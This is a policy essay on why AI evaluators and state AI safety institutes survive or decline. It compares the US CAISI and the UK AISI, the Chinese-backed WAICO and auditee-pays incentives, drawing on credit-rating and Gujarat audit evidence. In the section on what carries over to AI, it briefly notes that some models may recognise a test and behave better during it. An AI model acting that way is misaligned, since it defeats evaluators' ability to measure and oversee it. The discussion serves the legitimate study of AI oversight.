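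The same method would also make it cheaper to open an evaluator, so there would be more of them looking for clients, and they would have less to distinguish them. **Mutualism between institutes and evaluators could therefore increase competition among the evaluators.**

A large organisation can also adopt a method from a small one. ISO based part of its standard for measuring emissions on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, and the Protocol remained in wide use afterwards. Something similar could happen to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum conditions, if ISO and IEC wanted a text to start from.

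### How a division of labour might form

Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argue in *A theory of emerging order within institutional complexes* (2014) that overlap turns into specialisation. When two international institutions make rules on the same subject, governments can favour whichever suits them, and the institutions compete for authority. But a government that belongs to both may lose the benefits of each if their rules contradict each other. Such governments therefore press each institution to concentrate on what it does best, which produces an unplanned division of labour.

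Shared members are essential to this kind of specialisation and mutual help. That fits the finding in the previous section that overlapping intergovernmental organisations survive longer only where they have member states in common.

Sharing members does not always lead organisations to divide the work, though. Nearly every country belongs to the three UN conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification, which governments adopted between 1992 and 1994. Their subjects overlap. Clearing a forest, for instance, affects all three. In 2001 their secretariats set up a group to coordinate the work. More than a decade later, Abbott and colleagues found that the group still did little beyond sharing information, and that the desertification secretariat had been working on climate change because more money was available for it. All three conventions have survived, but with much less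 division of labour than Gehring and Faude's theory would suggest.

State institutes have a version of the link the theory requires. The American government belongs to the international network and also runs NIST, so it has a reason to keep their testing instructions from conflicting. UK AISI describes the network's guidance as a complement to NIST's, as the theory predicts, but an organisation would probably say that even if the theory were wrong.

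For evaluators, which have no member states, the nearest equivalent is a shared client. An AI company that hires two evaluators has little reason to pay for the same test twice, so it might steer one towards biology and the other towards deception. This is an extension of the theory, and a company that wanted a second opinion would have both evaluators run the same test.

### One central body or many

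If organisations reliably specialised and helped one another on their own, there would be less need to centralise them. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered whether to centralise in *Fragmentation and the future* (2020), drawing on the history of trade, security and environmental institutions.

One argument for a central AI organisation is that governments would only have to send delegates to one set of meetings, which matters most to poor countries with few diplomats. A central body would also have more political power, since countries and companies would find it harder to ignore.

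However, a single body would be slow to set up and hard to change, which is a serious fault when the technology changes every few months. If it turned out badly, there would be no alternative. It would also have to choose between strict rules, which discourage countries from joining, and weak rules that everyone can accept.

"Forum shopping", in which a country takes a problem to whichever body is likely to give it the answer it wants, could support either side. It lets countries avoid strict rules, but it also lets them bypass a deadlocked body. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central organisation could be worse than having many, and that fragmentation would probably continue for the time being. They recommended that researchers watch whether the many bodies were organising themselves or were inadequate.

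Maas developed the argument in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), pointing out that having several centres allows institutions to experiment and learn from one another. Reviewing the book in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) finds this rather optimistic. Fragmentation has left many countries out. In 2024 the UN estimated that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries had joined none.

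Chesterman mainly objects that talk of designing institutions assumes someone has the power to choose them. Governments and AI companies hold different kinds of power and have no common plan. In discussions in 2024, UN members did not want an ambitious new institution and lacked the money for one. He adds that major changes to international institutions have generally required a crisis, such as the First World War, which led to the League of Nations.

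This seems right, and it partly weakens the view. Overlap may last simply because nobody can end it, in which case its persistence is not evidence that the organisations specialise or help one another. That evidence has to come from what the organisations do.

### Whether AI institutions have specialised

The largest study of this overlap is *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. A *regime complex* is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue, with none in charge of the others. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), by Guey, Bougault and colleagues, Geith and his co-authors coded more than a hundred institutions and found that they were concentrated in Europe and differed only slightly in what they do.

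The mapping counts against the view, but not decisively. It was made at one date, so it cannot show whether the institutions, most of which were young, are becoming more specialised. Sorting by function also misses other kinds of specialisation, since two bodies that both write guidelines might write them for different countries. The mapping covers AI governance in general, so it is only indirect evidence about organisations that test models. Among those, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Transluce have distinct specialities, but the four sets of testing instructions suggest less specialisation in standards.

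Guey and colleagues looked for niches of a different kind. They compared fifteen international laws, declarations and organisations, including the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025. They read the public documents of each and scored how much emphasis it puts on several principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

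The result ranges from −2 to +3. A negative number means a body stresses rights and safety, and a positive one means it stresses national sovereignty and helping poorer countries catch up. A second score, from 0 to 1, measures how open membership is. These are eight of the fifteen.

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth of membership |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 |
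| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Network of state institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine membership open to every country with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. The 2023 initiative is a declaration, so no organisation combined the two before WAICO. Abbott, Green and Keohane would expect founders to look for this kind of gap.

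How empty it is depends on where one draws the line. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to everyone and has a positive score. Raising one of its scores by half a point, the smallest step on the scale, would put it level with the Chinese initiative. Guey and colleagues reasonably place UNESCO near the centre because it combines development with human rights, but a different coder might not. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether other people would give the same scores.

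They also scored WAICO from statements of intent but several of the others from negotiated legal texts, which are bound to be more specific. And they left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership that works on closing the digital divide. They answer that it is a technical agency and does not make general rules for AI. That may be so, but almost any organisation is unique if one defines its niche narrowly enough.

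The bigger difficulty is that "niche" in the ecological sense includes an organisation's funders and clients, whereas the gap Guey and colleagues found is only a set of principles that no other organisation combines. An unusual set of principles does not provide income, and in June 2026 they noted that nobody had said who would fund WAICO.

### Whether the Chinese organisation exists yet

Representatives of 29 countries later signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first of them to approve the agreement, and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

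WAICO's legal position is less clear. A Russian report, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, says in one place that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, and in another that this is when the Russian decree accepting it takes effect. WAICO has nonetheless held its first summit, in Beijing.

Guey and colleagues made predictions that can now be roughly checked. They expected mostly developing countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first 29 members included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. They also expected no political test for membership. Nothing in the published accounts suggests one, and China has since invited the European Union and the United States to join.

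The last prediction was that few WAICO members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies that profess shared democratic values. The overlap does appear to be small, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both. No EU country was a member of WAICO in October, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*.

These results fit the idea that WAICO filled a gap, but they fit ordinary rivalry between China and the United States just as well. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative, joined by the EU, to secure the supply of AI and chips. Countries may simply be choosing sides. If so, Gehring and Faude's theory would not predict a division of labour, because few governments would belong to both camps and so have a reason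 to reconcile them.

WAICO may not stay in its niche either. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed the department at the first summit, and that an Iranian official said some other members liked the idea. Ethics is already the subject of UNESCO's recommendation. This is only one country's proposal, but it fits Abbott and colleagues' claim that intergovernmental organisations expand until they overlap with their neighbours.

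### Two ways to check the view

For AI testing, this view implies that **at most two of the thirteen evaluators counted at the start of 2026 will close or join another organisation by the end of 2029**, whereas the crowding view implies at least three. This prediction is inferred from climate and environmental bodies. A low number would be only weak evidence for the view, because plentiful funding would also keep the number low.

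Watching what happens to other organisations when one closes would help test this view. If two evaluators were mainly competitors, the survivor should find it easier to hire and raise money, but if they mainly helped each other, it should be worse off because it has lost a source of methods, trained staff or credibility. Similarly, if a state institute stopped publishing its test methods, evaluators who relied on them would have to pay for the work themselves.

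## The view that sponsors decide which institutes last: the United States and Britain compared

If evaluators rely on methods that a state institute publishes, it matters who can tell it to stop publishing. Resource dependence theory is about that kind of power. The American management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set it out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that to understand what an organisation does, one should look first at the outsiders who supply what it needs.

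### What gives a supplier power

An organisation depends more on a supplier when the resource supplied is important. Importance depends partly on size, such as the share of a budget that comes from one donor, and partly on *criticality*, meaning how badly the organisation would cope without the resource. Electricity is a small part of most offices' costs, but little work gets done in a power cut. Similarly, a state institute could not do its main job without access to unreleased models, however little that access costs.

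The supplier must also have discretion over the resource. A ministry that is legally bound to pay an institute a fixed sum has little power over the institute, whereas one that can change the sum every year has a lot. Someone who doesn't own the resource can also have discretion by controlling access to it or writing the rules for its use.

A supplier has less power over an organisation that can get the same resource elsewhere, or that has something the supplier needs. For example, a developer that wants a government's approval for a new model may be unable to refuse the government's testers. Pfeffer and Salancik added that organisations are more likely to obey a demand when the supplier can see whether they have done so, and a supplier can easily see whether an institute has published a report.

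Companies can reduce their dependence on a supplier by keeping stocks, finding other suppliers, signing long contracts, buying the supplier or giving its people seats on the board. They can also lobby for a law that suits them. A state institute cannot buy its government and usually has little income of its own, but it can benefit from a multi-year budget, allies in other departments, or a law that makes it harder to close.

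The theory also covers leaders. Pfeffer and Salancik expected powerful outsiders to affect who gets the top job and who loses it.

On this view, a state institute's survival depends on its government's priorities, not on how many rivals it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute has a 2 per cent risk of closing each year if its government is supportive and a 20 per cent risk if its government has lost interest. If eight institutes have supportive governments and two do not, we should expect 0.56 closures a year. If five more supportive governments open institutes, the expected number rises to 0.66, but only because more institutes could close. The risk to each of the original ten stays the same, whereas organisational ecologists would expect the newcomers to change it.

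The theories also differ on change. Hannan and Freeman thought that radical change endangers an organisation, while Pfeffer and Salancik saw adapting to a supplier's demands as a normal way to survive.

The American and British institutes are useful for comparing these views. Their governments announced both in November 2023, and both test models by voluntary agreement, without regulatory powers. The leaders who founded them, Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, had left office by the end of January 2025. The number of state institutes worldwide is the same for both, so that number alone cannot explain why their fortunes have differed.

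### The American centre

The institute faced its first crisis on the day Donald Trump returned to office, when the government's personnel office suggested in a memo that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, who are mostly recent hires. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter essay from early 2025, points out that this described virtually everyone at the institute. The personnel office later clarified that it was not directing agencies to fire anyone, and the threat passed. The memo was part of a general effort to cut costs, so the institute might have lost nearly all its staff without the administration deciding to close it.

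Trump also repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours of taking office. The institute had been created by a directive from Biden and had no law of its own to protect it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

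FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's new director. White House officials removed him four days later, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent, NIST, was standing in.

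In May, White House officials had the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June they told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI security. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials behind the halt. The centre kept testing models internally.

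The centre's tests seem to have had little effect on decisions. It had apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them. But Transformer attributes the controls to a struggle among people close to the president, in which the centre had a marginal role.

The centre's name changed a second time after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017, used the new term by 30 September 2026. By 12 October the centre's name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

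That day CNA relayed a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. Six months earlier, at about the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former officials described a looser arrangement in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), saying that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources. The centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

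The theory explains most of this quite well. The people who removed the director and stopped the reports were free to do both, and the centre had no other sponsor to turn to. Both of its new names matched the vocabulary of the officials above it.

The theory explains the centre's funding less well, at least if one treats the government as a single sponsor. The centre's appropriation was the same under Biden and Trump, and it did not change after officials began to fear what Mythos could do. Congress sets the budget, while the White House controls most of the centre's authority, so a change in one sponsor's priorities need not affect what the other supplies.

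### The bill to give it a legal basis

Members of Congress have tried to make the centre harder to abolish. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would establish the centre in law and give it its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The version the committee considered, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (House Science Committee, 2026), authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. This permits the spending, but Congress must appropriate the money separately. Obernolte considered $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House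 Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

An earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, went further. ArcaMax reports that it would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre keep fees from licensing independent verification organisations, which are evaluators that a public authority has approved to check AI systems. The fees would have given the centre income that did not depend on yearly votes in Congress. The draft never became a bill, but Obernolte and Trahan introduced some of its ideas in July as the FRONTIER Act.

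The committee's bill would reduce the centre's dependence on the White House by requiring the president's staff to include the centre's director whenever they convened agencies to discuss AI policy, and by letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These rules might have made it harder to leave the centre out of the decisions about Mythos and Fable.

The bill offers much less protection for the centre's reports. The director, chosen by the commerce secretary, could publish evaluations but would not have to. Information from a developer could not become public without the developer's consent. The bill also rules out any regulatory power for the centre, and lets the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on appointments and pay.

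The section that creates the centre would expire five years after becoming law. If it became law in January 2027, it would lapse in January 2032, about nine months before the end of the last year for which it authorises money.

The bill appears to have stalled. PolicyRisk's legislative tracker entry, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, still listed it as in committee in late August, and there is no sign that the full House has voted on it since. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may not hurt the bill, since Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

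### The British institute

Britain renamed its institute first. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

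It is unclear how much the institute's work changed. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* suggests that "safety" had also covered misinformation and the effects of AI on society, but quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". If he was right, the institute moved closer to its government's priorities without changing its work. The American centre also dropped "safety" four months later, so dropping the word is weak evidence of how well a government will treat its institute.

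The British institute has had far more money and could plan further ahead. DSIT, its parent department at the time, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The £240 million for those four years came from a £2 billion plan to promote AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

This was a cut of about 9 per cent before inflation. At 2 per cent inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. The government reversed course in October 2026 by promising the extra £120 million mentioned earlier, equal to half of the four-year plan. A four-year plan therefore does not guarantee an institute's budget, but it does allow the institute to offer longer contracts.

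In July 2026 the institute faced a different test of its security when Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT and began to merge its work into a larger department for business, science and trade. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, asked for reassurance that the institute would keep up its momentum. He expected the new department to take twelve months, or about three generations of AI models, to get going.

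The British institute survived even though it was a directorate of DSIT with no more legal protection than its American counterpart. A September letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), shows that the minister for AI gained the right to attend Cabinet and a post in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The extra money came a month later. This fits the view that support from the government as a whole matters more than the survival of any one ministry.

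The British institute also has allies in several parts of government. Transformer reports that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. A minister who wanted to close it would probably face objections from colleagues who use its work.

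Members of Parliament have less influence over the institute. In a September 2026 letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complains that a request to meet the institute went unanswered for almost two months. The committee can ask questions but does not set the institute's budget, so resource dependence theory would predict a slow reply, though a full schedule would explain the delay equally well.

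The institute needs access to the most advanced models, which British ministers cannot supply because American companies make them. The controls on Mythos and Fable showed that the American government can restrict the export of such models. If American companies or officials cut off access for long, the institute could lose much of its purpose even if its budget were intact.

### How large the gap in funding is

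Transformer puts the British institute's funding at "almost six times" the American centre's, while the Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. Neither explains how it calculated its ratio, but the two ratios are compatible.

Estimates of the American centre's budget differ mainly in how they treat a loan. The centre has $10 million from Congress and a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Transformer counts half of the loan and puts the year's total at about $15 million, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress.

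They also seem to use different British years. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the possible ratios are as follows.

| American funding, fiscal 2026 | British budget for 2025/26: £66m (about $88m) | British budget for 2026/27: £60m (about $80m) |
|---|---|---|
| $10m from Congress | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| $15m, including half the loan | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The published ratios match the bottom left and top right cells. Either British year is defensible, because the American fiscal year runs from October to September and the British one from April to March, so American fiscal 2026 overlaps each British year by six months.

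The ratio of eight is better for judging how much lasting support each government gives, since an agency normally has to repay a loan, and the ratio of six for judging what the two could spend that year. Neither ratio includes the £120 million promised in October.

The British money also covers a wider range of work. The institute's description of itself, "AI Security Institute", mentions more than £15 million in research grants, so some of its budget probably goes to outsiders. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times the American centre's staff. The funding gap is larger, so the British institute could spend up to about twice as much per employee.

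### Closeness to the White House

Closeness to the White House might help the American centre, though so far the White House has mostly looked like a threat to it. Some people told the Associated Press that this closeness could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios, one of the two men due to oversee the centre's officials, told Congress in July that the centre would benefit from more resources.

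The White House official who described the October move blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This is plausible, given how little the centre's tests seem to have mattered when it was two levels down in that department. In Britain, observers treat Leung's position as the prime minister's adviser as a sign of the institute's strength, so being close to power is evidently not the problem in itself.

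Much depends on what the White House asks for in return. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. When the Associated Press described the new arrangement in November, the centre had not resumed its reports or gained a permanent director, and its budget was still $10 million. That supports the critics for now, though a few weeks is too short to judge. Better signs would be a request for more money in the president's next budget and a published report that embarrassed a company the administration likes.

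### Rival agencies

Organisational ecologists could answer that the centre's real problem is competition from other parts of the American government. The June executive order set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Wall Street Journal found that some officials thought the order gave work the centre was already doing to a new group. A national security memo from the same week discussed AI threats and mentioned security officials but not the centre.

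Congress might give the centre another rival. In November two members of the House, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to examine a model, which could be extended by another 30. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, so the centre might still have a role. Some lawmakers have also considered moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State.

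NIST itself has a second testing programme, a platform called AI Technology Evaluation, which it launched in July to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform could support the centre's work as easily as compete with it.

These agencies seem to want the same niche as the centre, and they have advantages over it, such as security clearances and, for the National Security Agency, a much larger organisation behind it. If one of them took over pre-release testing, the centre could lose its best reason for existing, as ecologists would predict.

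However, the order of events fits the sponsor explanation better. White House officials removed Burns in April, before the executive order created the new process. The rivals became interested as models grew capable of serious cyberattacks and the president's advisers began to treat testing as a security matter. This change in priorities seems to have produced the competition. The president's staff also decide which agency gets the work, whereas in the ecological model no one assigns niches.

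OpenAI's role complicates this. The company called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and spoke to officials about preserving its power. Developers may prefer a civilian tester they know to a security agency that could delay their models. Their support helps the centre, but the centre then depends on them as well as on the White House, and has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

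### Why two institutes are too few

Neither institute has closed, so comparing them cannot show why institutes close. At most, the comparison shows that governments affect an institute's money, leaders and freedom to publish, which is useful to know but which few organisational ecologists would deny.

The two institutes also differed from the start. Britain initially gave its institute over £100 million, and that money alone might explain the institute's later strength, whatever the government's priorities were. The British institute began as a new unit with direct political backing, while the American one began inside an old standards agency. A British prime minister with a majority also controls both the budget and the ministries, whereas an American president shares that control with Congress.

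The American and British institutes also face different amounts of competition at home, even though the worldwide number of institutes is the same for both. The United States has more evaluators and leading developers, and probably more agencies with a claim to test models. An ecologist could therefore say that the American centre is weaker because its surroundings are more crowded. Two cases are too few to separate this effect from that of the American government's priorities.

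Governments' priorities are also hard to measure independently of their results. Inferring from a budget cut that a government has lost interest in an institute makes the theory impossible to disprove. A change of government is also a poor measure here, because the American centre's worst period began about 15 months after Trump took office, and the British institute has kept its support through two changes of prime minister.

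A fairer test would record each government's stated plans first and then follow all ten state institutes for several years. Researchers could see whether an institute's fortunes tracked its government's plans or the number of organisations doing similar work nearby. Ten institutes is a small sample, but their governments have very different budgets and political systems.

The American centre may provide a sharper test on its own. If Congress gives the National Security Agency a legal duty to review models and also raises the centre's budget to at least $20 million, resource dependence theory implies that **the centre will still exist at the end of 2029, despite having a stronger rival for its main task**. This is an inference from research on other organisations. If the National Security Agency absorbed the centre while Congress and the White House still supported it, that would support the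 crowding view.

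## The view that competition for clients rewards lenient evaluators

An AI company that pays its evaluator has much the same power over it as a government has over its institute, except that the company can also switch to a rival evaluator. Economists who study auditing worry about this. In an *auditee-pays* arrangement, the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner, as listed companies do with their auditors. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), leading AI developers also choose and pay for their own evaluations.

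### How leniency pays

Suppose an evaluator finds worrying but ambiguous evidence about a client's model, and could write either a strict report or a lenient one. The client's future fees are worth $10 million, and a strict report would lower the chance of keeping the client by 30 percentage points. A strict report would therefore cost the evaluator $3 million on average (0.3 × $10 million).

If the evaluator writes a lenient report and somebody later exposes it, the evaluator loses $20 million in other business and legal costs. When the chance of exposure is p, leniency costs $20 million × p on average. This is less than the $3 million gain from leniency if p is below 15 per cent. All the numbers are invented, but changing one at a time shows how much each affects the result.

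| Change to the example | Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The client can switch evaluators more easily, so strictness lowers the chance of keeping it by 60 points | 30% |
| The client also buys other services, which brings its future business to $50 million | 75% |
| The evaluator is small and has only $5 million to lose | 60% |
| The evaluator is large and has $200 million to lose | 1.5% |

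The second row depends on the number of evaluators. The more there are, the more easily a developer can replace a strict one. But several evaluators might also test the same model, and one might find what another left out. That would make a lenient evaluator more likely to be exposed, so having more evaluators does not necessarily make evaluations more lenient.

Leniency can spread without anyone calculating its benefits. In a hypothetical market of 100 client companies, half use strict evaluators and half use lenient ones. Each year 40 per cent of the strict evaluators' clients leave, compared with 10 per cent of the lenient ones' clients, and those who leave pick a new evaluator at random. The strict evaluators would have about 27 clients after five years and eventually about 20. By then they would have lost more than half their business, and some would probably have closed, even though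 no evaluator had changed its standards or taken a bribe.

Developers can get lenient reports even from evaluators who are all equally strict. If three honest evaluators each have an independent 30 per cent chance of missing a certain problem, a developer that could hire all three and publish only the most favourable report would have about a 66 per cent chance of publishing one that misses it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping, and waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and AI companies.

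### What happened with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate securities backed by mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to another that would give it. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

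House prices fell so far that even careful agencies would have had to downgrade many securities. Ordinary corporate bonds provide better evidence that competition mattered. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch, the third large agency, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became more generous and worse at predicting which companies would default.

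Exposure did not put the rating agencies out of business. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states, yet the same three agencies still dominate the market. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, by contrast, collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron failed. Enron had paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Andersen's clients could move to other large accounting firms that were not implicated in the scandal, whereas all three rating agencies had made much the same mistakes. If AI evaluators were all lenient in the same way, exposure might not close any of them either.

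### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problems that arise when auditees pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required its more polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit from an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan persuaded the state's pollution regulator to try a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

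The trial covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers chose 233 of them at random to have audits under new rules, while the rest carried on as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers went back to some of the plants to repeat the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

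Auditors under the old system failed to report most violations. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot) in their chimney gases, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

The new rules made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, which suggests that the old arrangement led to the false reports, rather than a few dishonest firms.

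Pollution fell too, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The improvement was modest, but the regulator had changed only how it learned what the plants emitted. The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central pool might get much less of the benefit.

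### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators face the same temptation, since they depend on repeat business from companies that prefer favorable results. Some also sell other things to those companies. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses private data companies that test models with secret questions and have leading developers as clients. Secret questions stop developers from training on the test, but they also make it hard for outsiders to check a result, so a lenient score is less likely to be discovered.

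Repeat measurements would be harder to use in AI evaluation. An engineer can go back to a chimney and check whether the first reading was right. AI evaluators often have no agreed limit to compare a model with, and two honest teams can get different answers from the same model by setting up the test differently. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that results are hard to apply outside the test settings. Some models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. A second team could still check whether the first had done what it claimed, which would catch the kind of made-up results that were common in Gujarat.

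An auditor who upset one of Gujarat's hundreds of plants could expect to work for others, but there are only a few leading AI developers, so an evaluator that fell out with one or two might lose much of its market. Random assignment would also make less sense in AI, because a specialist in biology cannot do a cybersecurity test. The law also required Gujarat's plants to accept an audit, whereas most AI developers can decline.

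Some evaluators, such as METR, accept no payment from AI companies or their employees. A developer can't withhold fees from these evaluators, but it can still limit their access to its models and products. METR has disclosed, according to NPR, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence for a different reason, its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

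In one respect, AI evaluators may have more to fear from exposure than the factory auditors did. Thousands of people try to break a new model within days of its release, and some publish what they find, so an evaluator that had overlooked an obvious weakness would soon look foolish. But this scrutiny only reveals faults that appear in ordinary use. If a model has a very small chance of causing a disaster, years could pass before anyone learned that a reassuring report was wrong.

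### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would provide *embedded evaluators*, outside staff who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks as testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work.

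Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the companies set up a joint business group to bring Claude to large firms, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude. Days earlier Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If Accenture also evaluated OpenAI, it would have the same conflict of interest.

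The table of invented numbers suggests two opposite effects. The Claude business gives Accenture more to lose from annoying Anthropic than the evaluation fees alone would. But even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could easily afford to lose such a client, unlike a specialist evaluator. It might also lose work in many other industries if there were a scandal. Faculty's own managers, however, depend on the contract far more than the parent company does.

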